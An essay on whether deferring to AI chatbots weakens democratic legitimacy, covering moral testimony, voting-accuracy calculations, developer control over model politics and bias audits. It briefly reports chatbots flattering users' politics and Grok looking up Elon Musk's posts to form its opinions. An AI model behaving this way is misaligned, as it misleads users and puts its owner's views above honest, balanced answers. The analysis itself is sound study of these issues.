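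Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". An AI system may win support by working well, then lose it as governments rely on it more and people notice what they can no longer control. The experiment can't show whether this will happen over time, since each person read a few short descriptions on one occasion. It also can't show how much support a good appeals process would win back, because the descriptions presented the problems without any remedy.

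None of these experiments isolates the effect of how contested an issue is. The closest evidence is that British and Japanese respondents were fairly open to AI handling routine administration but less so when decisions were complex or needed discretion. But complex decisions aren't necessarily divisive. Calculating a pension can be very complex without dividing the public, and Ana's minimum-wage question is divisive even when the arithmetic is simple. Wuttke and colleagues found similar reactions for taxes, welfare and bail, but all three involve applying existing rules to individuals. A better test would describe the same AI, with the same accuracy and oversight, and vary only whether the issue it decides is contested.

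### Working for an algorithm

People might become more willing to let AI govern as they get used to it in daily life. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested this in a field experiment with more than 1,500 American workers, summarised in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026).

In 2023, workers on an online platform took paid jobs, and either an algorithm or a human manager appeared to assign them to a task. Some got the assignment they wanted, which paid $3, and the rest got one that paid $1. Both assignments involved the same work, reading and classifying comments by experts. Some workers read about the benefits of AI, some about its risks, and others about fashion. Several days later, in a survey that seemed unrelated, they said whether they would support algorithms instead of humans for decisions such as granting parole, placing police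 patrols and allocating food aid.

Having an algorithm as a boss made people less satisfied with their assignment and worse at the work. But it did not change their views on AI in public policy, even among workers it had assigned to the lower-paid work. People apparently didn't connect their experience with the algorithm to how the state should make decisions.

Workers who had read comments about benefits such as greater consistency became more supportive of AI in government, and those who had read about risks such as racial bias became less supportive. This happened even when the information contradicted their earlier beliefs. The positive comments had a small effect, about 0.04 points on the researchers' standardised scale, but it was still there days later.

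The result suggests that using chatbots every day won't by itself make people want AI to govern. But a single assignment from an algorithm is a much weaker experience than years of conversation with a chatbot, and only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT at the time. Margalit sees a perhaps temporary opportunity to build a coalition across the political spectrum on how to govern AI. Political parties had not yet taken clear sides on AI in government, and once they do, voters may follow their party's position instead of weighing the information.

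## Does deference to AI weaken democratic legitimacy?

Most people say they don't want an AI to make political decisions, but they can still adopt an AI's opinion and vote based on it. Whether democracy loses anything when many people do this depends on what makes a democratic decision legitimate, and "legitimate" has two senses.

Normative legitimacy is a decision procedure's right to bind people, and perceived legitimacy is people's belief that it has that right. The two can differ, since the public may fully trust a government that secretly alters the vote count, and the losers of an honest election may be sure it was stolen. Surveys and experiments measure only perceived legitimacy, so the effect of deference on normative legitimacy is largely a question for philosophers.

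### Taking someone's word on a moral question

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot how much weight her state should give to lost jobs, adopts its answer without judging the reasons for it, and votes accordingly. Many philosophers think there is something wrong with forming a moral belief this way. In a common example, it seems odd to take a friend's word that eating meat is wrong, though hardly anyone objects to taking the friend's word that animals can suffer.

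Hills (2013) argues in *Moral Testimony* that people who accept a moral claim purely on someone's say-so may know that it is true without understanding why. On her account, understanding is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a policy is unjust can follow an explanation of the injustice, give one in their own words, and work out what to think about similar cases.

Ana would lack these abilities. If the legislature exempted workers under 18 from the measure, or doubled the increase, she would have to ask the chatbot again to decide whether to support it. She also couldn't explain her vote to a neighbour who had lost a job because of the measure.

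Hills adds that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change only because someone said it was right does the right thing, but the action lacks moral worth. Hills treats understanding why an action is right as an ideal, but accepts that people with poor moral judgement may do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told.

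A vote also affects other people, who probably care more about the result than about the moral worth of Ana's action. The philosopher David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so they must sometimes defer to a moral expert. This extends the track-record argument to morality, since Ana would be less likely to vote for an injustice if she followed an adviser who was right more often than she was.

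But nobody can observe how often an adviser is right about morality. In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen places a 2009 paper by Sarah McGrath among the explanations that focus on such problems, including the difficulty of identifying moral experts. A chatbot has no track record on *w*, the weight Ana gives to lost dollars, so she can't use Enoch's argument unless she has another reason to think the chatbot's moral judgement is better than hers.

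*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) suggests one such reason. In one example, a couple wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. They ask a friend because they would benefit from one of the answers and don't trust themselves to be impartial. If Ana owned a café with minimum-wage staff, she might want an outside opinion on *w* for the same reason.

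Sliwa does not extend her defence to controversial questions. She thinks it is a mistake to adopt a friend's view that eating meat is wrong, even if the friend is generally reliable, because other reliable people disagree and asking one of them would have produced the opposite belief. She compares this to owning a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake. The owner can't settle the matter by picking an expert. By this standard, Ana shouldn't defer on *w* to a chatbot or to anyone else.

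Still, Ana wouldn't necessarily do better on her own. Hills points out that moral disagreement gives us as much reason to doubt our own judgement as an adviser's. If Ana has to vote on Tuesday and has no firm view, the controversy is a reason to doubt any answer she might give, including one she reaches by herself.

Knutzen's compromise distinguishes between forming a belief and keeping it. Accepting a moral claim on trust can be reasonable when a decision is urgent, or when people have more important things to do than reflect on every moral question. But Knutzen thinks something has gone wrong if a person still holds the belief only on trust 20 years later, whereas nobody would mind if they had kept a belief about arctic foxes that way. So there is a good excuse for a voter who defers on 30 obscure measures the night before an election, but not for one who follows a chatbot on the minimum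 wage at every election for 20 years.

A chatbot can also help people understand a question. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can provide moral understanding when it works as a cooperative exchange rather than mainly through deference. Ana could ask the chatbot for its reasons, raise objections and test harder cases, which would exercise the abilities Hills describes. But she doesn't have to, and in some experiments people followed moral advice as readily when it came without reasons as when it came with them. Enoch traces the unease about moral deference to a wider unease about opaque evidence in moral matters, and a language model's verdict without reasons is very opaque.

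### Parties, unions and newspapers

Citizens already vote on cues from parties, unions and newspapers, often without judging the reasons behind them. The objections to moral deference apply to these sources too, so deferring to AI instead would weaken democratic legitimacy only if AI is a worse source to follow.

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed four mechanisms that let citizens rely on experts whose work they can't fully understand. *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) describes them as solidarity, overlapping understanding, competition and sanctions. The table applies them to two advisers on Ana's ballot measure.

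| Mechanism | Restaurant workers' union | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Solidarity: the adviser shares the citizen's aims | Members and leaders both want higher pay | It can work from aims the user states, but it has no stake in the result |
| Overlapping understanding: some people know enough to check the adviser | Some members and journalists know labour economics | Economists can check its facts, but nobody can fully trace how it reached a verdict |
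| Competition: rivals expose mistakes | Employers' groups answer its public claims | Rivals don't see what it tells a user in private |
| Sanctions: bad advisers pay a price | Members can vote the leaders out | Users can switch to another product |

The union also has an obvious bias, which makes its advice easier to use. Even a café owner can use its endorsement, as a reason to vote against the measure. If a chatbot leans toward the measure, Ana can't easily tell whether this comes from its training text, its developer's choices or the way she worded her question.

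A chatbot is easier to inspect than a union leader in one respect, because researchers can ask it thousands of questions under different conditions and publish the results, as they have done with questions about how to vote. Human intermediaries don't always meet Christiano's conditions either. American voters moved toward the positions of state legislators they may barely have known, and a newspaper's readers may not know what its owner wants.

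Prijić-Samaržija thinks citizens need both reliable mechanisms and evidence that they work, such as an institution's reputation or signs that an expert would find it hard to deceive them. Ana might have such evidence about a union she has belonged to for years. Her main evidence about the chatbot may be that it has helped her with recipes and tax forms, from which she can infer very little about its judgement on *w*.

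### Knowing better and the right to rule

*Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) argues that knowing better than others what justice requires does not give anyone a right to rule. This argument would apply even to an AI that knew better than any citizen. Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by giving commands. He calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A patient should often defer to a doctor, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis.

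Estlund requires a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He disqualifies some views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, so not everyone gets a veto. But many mistaken views still qualify. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, Estlund says, that would not entitle a state to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Likewise, a voter who doubts that a machine knows the correct *w* is neither crazy nor vicious, so the AI's superior knowledge, even if real, could not justify imposing its answer on her.

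Jason Brennan, who defends rule by the well informed, tries to avoid the fallacy of inferring a right to rule from expertise. According to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he argues that uninformed and irrational people should not be allowed to vote. His argument requires only that incompetent people have no right to rule others. But someone would still have to decide who is incompetent. Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, objects that any standard for choosing the most competent people will be partisan, so those who lose power will have good reason to think that others give their interests less weight. Letting an AI apply the standard would only move the dispute to the choice of AI.

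*Authority and Expertise* allows that an expert's authority could make up for a person's own unreliability, but only if obeying the expert doesn't lead to very similar problems. This condition is hard to meet with AI, because someone who can't judge a minimum-wage policy may be just as bad at judging which AI to obey about it.

In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher extended Estlund's concern to public decisions that rely on algorithms, a form of rule he called "algocracy". He argued that such systems threaten legitimacy because they are often too opaque for people to understand the decisions or take a meaningful part in them. He doubted that either resisting or accommodating these systems would fully solve the problem.

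These arguments are all about who holds power, so they count much more against delegating decisions to an AI than against deferring to one. If Ana asks a chatbot for advice on how to vote and follows it, she still casts her own vote, and the chatbot has no authority over her neighbours. Estlund explicitly allows citizens to form their opinions about justice from whatever sources they think best. This distinction between delegating and deferring is probably the strongest reply to the claim that deference undermines legitimacy.

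But under Estlund's theory, mass deference could still weaken the legitimacy of elections if it made them worse at finding good answers, even if each voter had sought the advice freely. He says that if fairness were all that mattered, a state could settle its elections by flipping a coin, since no one would have more influence than anyone else. People expect voting to do better than chance. Estlund compares it to a jury trial, whose verdicts bind people even when they are wrong, partly because trials tend to get things right.

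Deference to AI could weaken democratic legitimacy even when the AI is more accurate than any individual voter. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question with a correct answer. Each has a 55% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. They can instead follow an AI that is right 80% of the time.

| People who follow the AI | Average person's chance of being right | Majority's chance of being right |
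|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 57.5% | 87% |
| 200 | 60% | 80% |
| 1,001 | 80% | 80% |

When voters judge independently, their mistakes mostly cancel out, which is the idea behind the Condorcet jury theorem. People who follow the same AI make the same mistakes, so these don't cancel. Once 200 people follow it, they almost always decide the vote, and the majority is then wrong whenever the AI is. Deferring makes each of these people more accurate but makes the electorate as a whole less accurate.

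The example exaggerates the danger. Real voters already follow the same parties and news sources, so their errors were never independent, and chatbots don't give every user the same answer. The calculation also applies better to the job forecast than to *w*, which may have no correct value. How closely real elections resemble the example depends partly on how few companies supply the advice.

### Citizens' aims and experts' means

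Christiano's division of labour seems to leave room for AI. As Prijić-Samaržija describes it, citizens choose society's aims, while experts work out how to achieve them and help rule out policies that conflict with the evidence. Citizens may also treat someone they think wiser as a moral adviser, so long as nobody gets extra political power for being wise. Ana could therefore choose the aim and let a chatbot work out how to achieve it.

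Suppose she tells it that she wants to help low-paid workers. In the earlier example, one million workers gain $1,000 a year each, and 20,000 lose jobs paying $25,000. The chatbot has to decide how to measure help:

- If it counts people, there are 50 winners for every loser.
- If it counts dollars, the gains are twice the losses.
- If it gives priority to whoever ends up worst off, it may recommend a "no" vote because of the 20,000 who lose their jobs.

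Each measure is a reasonable way to pursue Ana's aim, and none involves a factual mistake. The chatbot also has to decide whether to count the higher prices customers pay and how to compare losses this year with gains in ten years. Each of these seemingly technical choices is partly about whose interests matter and how much.

Voters care about more than a policy's total effect on employment. *Minimum wages, morality, and efficiency* (2019) reports an experiment in which people voted on labour markets with and without a minimum wage after reading the employment effects of each. The average respondent would give up the minimum wage only if unemployment fell by at least 4.65 percentage points. People were also 11.1 percentage points less likely to support a minimum wage if it disproportionately affected minorities and women. An AI adviser that reported only total job losses would therefore omit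 information that changes people's votes. It could use 4.65 points as a standard trade-off, but individual voters need not share the average view.

A chatbot might still make politics more equal. Christiano thinks democracy should give citizens roughly equal conditions for understanding political decisions. A business lobby can hire economists to study Ana's ballot measure, and a free chatbot gives her some of the same help. In the German study of voting advice, people with the least interest in politics stood to gain the most from Gemini's recommendations, at least by the researchers' score.

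Wealthier people might pay for better models, but Christiano accepts some inequality in these conditions if everyone ends up with more than they would have under equality. A larger problem is that this reply depends on how people use the chatbot. Someone who learns from it is better able to judge the next measure, but someone who only takes its verdict is not and will need it again.

### A benchmark from deliberative polls

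People who disagree about the minimum wage could still agree on a good process for changing minds. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses this idea to assess the influence of chatbots. Its standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A representative sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the survey again.

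Hewitt and colleagues took the results of four American deliberative polls with 2,460 participants in total. They then had 4,088 other Americans rate some of the same 65 proposals before and after talking with one of six language models. About a quarter talked about travel, as a control group. The rest discussed their assigned topic for ten minutes on average, with a model that had not been instructed to persuade them.

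Proposals that gained or lost support after deliberation tended to move the same way after conversations with AI. The association was statistically significant both for proposals on US politics and for those on how chatbots should behave, and there was no sign of it in the control group. The six models had similar effects, which Hewitt and colleagues find reassuring because it suggests that no single model has an unusual influence. But it also means that Ana may gain little by checking one chatbot against another, which weakens the competition that Christiano's account relies on.

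On a scale from 0 to 10, deliberation in the polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while conversations with AI left it almost unchanged (+0.03). The overall spread of opinion widened slightly after people talked with AI, though not clearly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why AI did not bring opinions closer together, since a chatbot is less likely than a room of strangers to disagree with a user, but they did not test this.

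Deliberative polls are a contested standard. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the briefing materials and that no choice is free of bias. They also note that the method comes from a Western liberal tradition and that all their data are American. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed. Some critics might reject the standard altogether. A voter who opposes a policy on religious grounds has no particular reason to change her mind because a well-briefed sample did.

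A bias that the polls and the models share would also go unnoticed. In the UK experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, people moved toward progressive statements after using either a chatbot or a search engine. If briefing materials lean in a similar direction, a chatbot could match the polls closely and still be slanted.

The benchmark also can't detect deference, because it compares only how far and in which direction opinions moved. It would give the same score to a person who weighed the chatbot's reasons and a person who simply believed it. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a model could push users in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. This is one reason they don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They see a missing or negative association as a warning sign and recommend using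 the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and balance.

### Acceptance by the losing side

Democracies depend on what political scientists call losers' consent, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help secure it. Their 181 American participants voted on three proposals, including one to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour.

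Some participants first gave an AI a 45-minute spoken interview about their lives and views. Some saw a display that arranged interviewees by how strongly a language model predicted they would support each proposal, and could read about these people and hear clips of their interviews. Participants had the interview only, the display only, both, or neither. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

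Among people who hadn't given an interview, those who saw the display trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and felt they understood the decision better, by 0.77. They also seemed more willing to abide by it (0.34), but that estimate was much less certain. Their views on the policies did not measurably change.

The interview made people feel more heard, but it reduced the display's effect on trust from 0.71 to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If that is right, asking citizens for more input could make them harder to satisfy when they lose.

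The researchers faked the vote results so that every participant lost, and chose which interviewees to display so that average support matched the announced result. Supporters of the $30 wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw one that mostly supported it. This was a sensible way to study losers, but it means that trust rose in a procedure that had no normative legitimacy. One participant suspected that the percentages weren't real, then decided that the process was genuine after hearing their own voice among the clips.

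A government or company could use the same methods to win acceptance for a decision it had already made. The experiment also doesn't show how people react when an AI makes the decision, because participants believed they were losing to a majority of other people. In interviews afterwards, participants were comfortable with AI collecting and summarising opinions but did not want it to make the final decision.

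### Harmful and acceptable deference

Suppose one chatbot tells Ana to vote "yes" on a ballot measure. Another tells her that the measure is worth passing if she thinks a lost dollar matters less than twice as much as a gained one, and that the forecast of 20,000 lost jobs is disputed. She could accept the second answer without checking it and still make the value judgement herself. If she follows the first, she also accepts the chatbot's judgement of how much losses matter relative to gains, which she can't see and might reject if she could.

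Deference is also more harmful when the source has interests the voter can't discover, or when so many people rely on it that its mistakes decide elections. Without these problems, following a chatbot on an obscure measure seems no worse than following a union the voter has good reason to trust. Knowingly adopting a chatbot's *w* falls short of Hills's ideal, but it doesn't make the vote illegitimate, since citizens are free to take moral advice from anyone.

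Researchers could test whether people have accepted a chatbot's recommendation without understanding the argument for it by changing the facts after they agree. Suppose a chatbot recommends a "yes" vote because the gains exceed the losses in dollars, and participants agree. The researchers then tell them that the measure would eliminate 60,000 jobs instead of 20,000, raising the losses to $1.5 billion against gains of $1 billion. Participants who understood the argument should switch to "no" or explain why they haven't, while those who had only deferred would need to ask the chatbot again.

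## How much power over opinion does deference give to model developers?

A chatbot may answer millions of voters in the same week, and one company determines how it answers all of them. If those voters defer to the chatbot, the company gains some power over their opinions. How much power it gains depends on how precisely it can control the chatbot's political answers and on how many voters would follow the same answer.

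### How a developer shapes an answer

A developer chooses the text that a model learns from. If that text contains many more arguments for a higher minimum wage than against it, the model will probably produce the supporting arguments more readily. Nobody has to intend this, because the political balance of the text depends largely on what people happened to write.

The developer then has people compare answers and adjusts the model toward the ones they prefer. Suppose a few hundred raters compare two answers about Ana's ballot measure, one that opens with families in poverty and one that opens with small businesses that might close. If they prefer the first answer 60% of the time, training will push the model toward it, and the model may end up opening that way almost every time for millions of users.

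Some developers also write rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) prohibits models from steering users to advance the models' own agenda, whether by selective emphasis, leaving out viewpoints or refusing to discuss controversial topics. Under these rules, if a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side.

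These rules leave OpenAI many judgements to make. Its models should say plainly that slavery is wrong and answer directly wherever there is no valid opposing view, so someone has to decide which disputes are still open. The models should give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it. For Ana's measure, the proportions would depend on whether "people" means economists or voters.

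A business that builds its own product on OpenAI's models can replace the neutral default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model answers no and calls the policy contradictory. The company acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI does not want other companies' instructions to slant ChatGPT this way, but it gives businesses broad freedom in their own products.

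In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and "human agency", which means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity is still the default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from guesses about what they would like to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice.

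OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. Such judgement may well make them more useful, but outsiders can check a rule more easily than they can check a model's judgement.

### Changing Grok's politics

The quickest way to change a chatbot's politics is to edit its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's question. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk had criticised Grok for "parroting legacy media", and in early July 2025 xAI instructed it to assume that some information from the media was biased. Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation (Fortune, 2025).

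The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok at different times. By 6 July, xAI had told the chatbot to give "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, more than half of its answers had moved right, especially on the economy and the role of government, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). xAI could change Grok's politics within days and without retraining it, but it couldn't control the direction of the change very well. Some of Musk's interventions also led to extreme or offensive statements, which The Decoder says xAI later rolled back.

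An owner's views can affect a chatbot's answers even when nobody has asked for that. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts first. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for the company's or Musk's instead. xAI then instructed Grok to rely on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

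This case also shows how much the choice of sources matters. A chatbot with web search builds its answer from the pages it finds, so a developer can change the answer by changing which pages the chatbot uses. Grok's owner also runs Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, and Grok generates some of its entries. The company could therefore control both an answer and its source.

Refusals can slant a chatbot too. If it explained the case for Ana's measure but declined to discuss the case against, users would hear only one side. In OpenAI's view, refusing to discuss a polarising topic at all isn't neutral either, because it implicitly endorses the status quo.

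Governments can also put pressure on developers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order covers only government purchases, but a company that wants federal contracts may find it easier to adjust the model that voters use as well than to maintain a separate one for the government. The order's idea of neutrality can itself be disputed, because it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, which supporters of those policies would call a partisan judgement.

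### Measuring political slant

Most tests find that language models lean left, but the results depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models. All six leaned left on all three of the study's tests, but their answers shifted greatly when the prompt indicated that the user was a conservative Republican. Pollsters have long known that people answer differently depending on who interviews them. If a model treats a list of survey questions as coming from a liberal academic, its score will partly reflect how it responds to that kind of user.

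A model's measured politics also depend on how researchers ask. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight models the Political Compass Test, which scores people from left to right on economic issues and from libertarian to authoritarian on social ones. The researchers tried 300 combinations of language, framing, answer format and other details. Most models came out left-wing and libertarian on average, but the language, answer format and phrasing of the instructions all significantly affected their scores. In *Political Plasticity* (2026), adding politically biased material to the user's prompt moved models a good deal on economic freedom and much less on personal freedom. GPT-5 was one of the two models whose most probable answers moved furthest.

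An average can also hide differences between topics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model could be liberal overall and still take conservative positions on climate change. Ana needs to know how her chatbot leans on the minimum wage, which its overall score may not show.

Developers have published more reassuring figures. In October 2025 OpenAI reported a test of about 500 prompts for faults such as one-sided coverage, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. Most of those answers have nothing to do with politics, though. If 3.3% of them are political, as in the largest collection of conversations that Zu studied, then 0.01% of all answers is about 0.3% of the political ones, which is still very low.

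The following month Anthropic published a test that compares a model's replies to matching requests from opposite political sides. Anthropic rated its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed in 94% of cases, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for GPT-5. These results are consistent with the finding that models lean left, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still choose the left-wing answer when a questionnaire forces it to pick one.

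Every measure of neutrality needs a standard of comparison, and people disagree for political reasons about which standard to use. Suppose 60% of voters in Ana's state support the minimum-wage measure, but only 45% of its legislators do. A chatbot that recommended "yes" half the time would lean right compared with the voters and left compared with the legislators. Giving both sides equal space is another standard, but it can mislead on factual questions. A chatbot that gave equal space to the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves would make that claim look much more credible than most economists think it is.

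*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) has models predict votes on parliamentary proposals and compares the results with the official record. It also places models and parties on the same political map, which makes a model's score easier to interpret by showing which party the model resembles. But a parliament's votes can differ from its voters' views, and the same model might look left-wing in one country and moderate in another.

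### Influence without deference

A slanted model can change people's opinions while it helps them write. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed in their posts, and their answers to a survey afterwards also shifted.

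Newer experiments confirm this on more political subjects. In two experiments with 2,582 people in total, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) gave participants biased autocomplete suggestions (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes moved toward the AI's position, and neither warning them beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards reduced the shift.

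Warnings did work in conversations. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that telling people about partisan bias made ChatGPT about a quarter less persuasive. Warnings may work better there because people in a conversation can recognize an argument and answer it, whereas autocomplete supplies words for a thought they are still forming. Avoiding political topics might not solve the problem either. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how an opinionated assistant changes the writing process, notes that even an assistant meant to be neutral has to choose which framings and examples to suggest.

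Accepting a suggested phrase isn't deference, because the person isn't adopting a view on the grounds that the AI holds it. A developer could therefore affect public opinion through such suggestions even if nobody deferred to its model.

AI can also change what people appear to think. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how writing with AI changes the way readers see writers and their opinions. If Ana's neighbours use AI to write to their state legislator about the minimum wage, the legislator may misjudge what they want, even if the neighbours' views haven't changed.

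In the writing experiments, the researchers chose the model's bias. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* instead measured the positions that models already take, topic by topic, to predict which way each model would move people. It then tested the models' influence in an experiment on Americans and concluded that they do affect users' political attitudes. A developer might therefore shift opinion without meaning to.

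### Shared errors and shared weights

A majority can become less accurate when many people follow the same AI, as the earlier example of 1,001 voters showed. Its accuracy also depends on how many different AIs people follow. In the table, each voter has a 52% chance of being right on a question with a correct answer, and each AI has an 80% chance.

| Voters who follow an AI | How they are divided | Majority's chance of being right |
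|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90% |
| 50 | All follow the same AI | 87% |
| 200 | All follow the same AI | 80% |
| 200 | Two AIs with 100 followers each | 92% |
| 200 | Four AIs with 50 followers each | 95% |

A block of 200 voters who follow the AI almost always decides the vote, but when the AI is wrong and only 50 follow it, the other voters outvote them about a third of the time.

The last two rows show that deference can improve the result if people defer to different sources. Both rows rest on the assumption that the AIs make independent mistakes, which is optimistic because developers train their models on much of the same text. If all four AIs always made the same mistakes, the majority's chance of being right would fall back to 80%.

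Like the earlier calculation, this one assumes that the other voters make independent mistakes, and that all of an AI's followers get the same answer and obey it.

None of this applies to *w*, the weight that voters give to lost dollars, because it may have no correct value. In the earlier example, Ana's measure was worth passing for anyone whose *w* was below 2. Suppose 1,000 voters accept the same forecasts, and 550 of them have a *w* above 2 and plan to vote "no". If 200 of the voters, divided in the same proportions as the rest, adopt a chatbot's *w* of 1, the 110 opponents among them switch sides and the measure passes by 560 to 440.

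If the developer had trained the model to use a *w* of 3, the 90 supporters among the 200 would have switched instead, and the measure would have failed by 640 to 360. Nobody makes a factual mistake in either case. The model's single weight replaces the 200 different weights those voters would have used, so the developer's choice of weight during training decides the result.

### What limits this power

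OpenAI's ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and by October it was the fifth most visited website. But most of its users seldom ask about politics, and people can use several chatbots, so these figures overstate OpenAI's share of political advice. In the earlier calculation, average opinion moved by 0.45 points when 15% of voters consulted chatbots that moved them all 3 points in the same direction. If 60% of those voters used the same company's chatbot, that company would account for 0.27 of those 0.45 points.

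Competition would limit a developer's power more if rival models had different politics. The 2026 audit found that all six models it tested leaned left, and Hewitt and colleagues found that six models had similar effects on opinion. The number of chatbots also overstates the choice available, since different chatbots can run on the same model. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes two chatbots that governments built for their own staff. The UK's Redbox used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Switzerland's GovGPT uses one from Meta.

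Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its users are not bound by the original developer's choices. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that researchers can change such a model's political leaning in several languages by intervening while it produces an answer. However, few voters will ever do this themselves. Most would have to trust whoever modified the model, and that person would then have the power that the developer had.

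Sycophancy also weakens a developer's influence, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone can't push them all in one direction. OpenAI's 2026 rules rightly discourage it, but a model that stops adapting to its users' politics would expose them all to the same slant. Fair default answers therefore matter more as chatbots become less sycophantic.

Journalists noticed the change in Grok within days, partly because its answers changed abruptly and some were outrageous. A gradual change in which arguments a chatbot mentions first would be much harder to notice. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that people outside the major companies can see little of how those companies choose their models' settings, or how often they change them.

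Many people already distrust AI companies, even if they trust the chatbots, and a scandal could extend some of that distrust to the chatbots. But ChatGPT kept most of its influence despite the warnings about partisan bias, so a company caught slanting its model would probably keep some of its influence.

Broadcasters and search engines have had similar power for decades. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated in *The Fox News Effect* (2007) that the arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. An effect that small can decide a close election. But Fox's opponents could watch its programmes and reply to them, whereas nobody else sees what a chatbot tells a user.

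A search engine is closer to a chatbot, since it also answers privately and its owner decides what appears first. But a search engine usually shows several sources and lets users see who published them, while a chatbot combines its sources into one answer and determines how much weight each gets. Still, in the experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, a chatbot and a search engine moved political opinions by about the same amount.

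A developer can also affect policy without reaching the public, if officials rely on its model. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he often uses chatbots, particularly Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts, but his ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used them in his role as minister.

AlgorithmWatch also tested models with prompts like those officials might write. In one case, the prompt named the politician the official was addressing. Replacing a centre-left politician with a centre-right one reversed the model's answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supports, even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. The reversal didn't happen every time, and the tests were small. But they suggest that a developer's control is incomplete, because a detail the user adds can sometimes outweigh any default lean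 in the model. They also suggest that an official could mistake their own party's position for a neutral reading of the evidence.

### Remedies

Publishing a model's rules gives outsiders something to hold the company to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's rules as part of an effort to prevent a small group from controlling AI. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the company is asking people where they disagree with the latest version. But OpenAI still makes the final decision, and it admits that its models don't yet fully follow the rules. Published rules also can't reveal a slant that comes from the training text or the raters, and there is little evidence that publishing them makes a model's answers less slanted.

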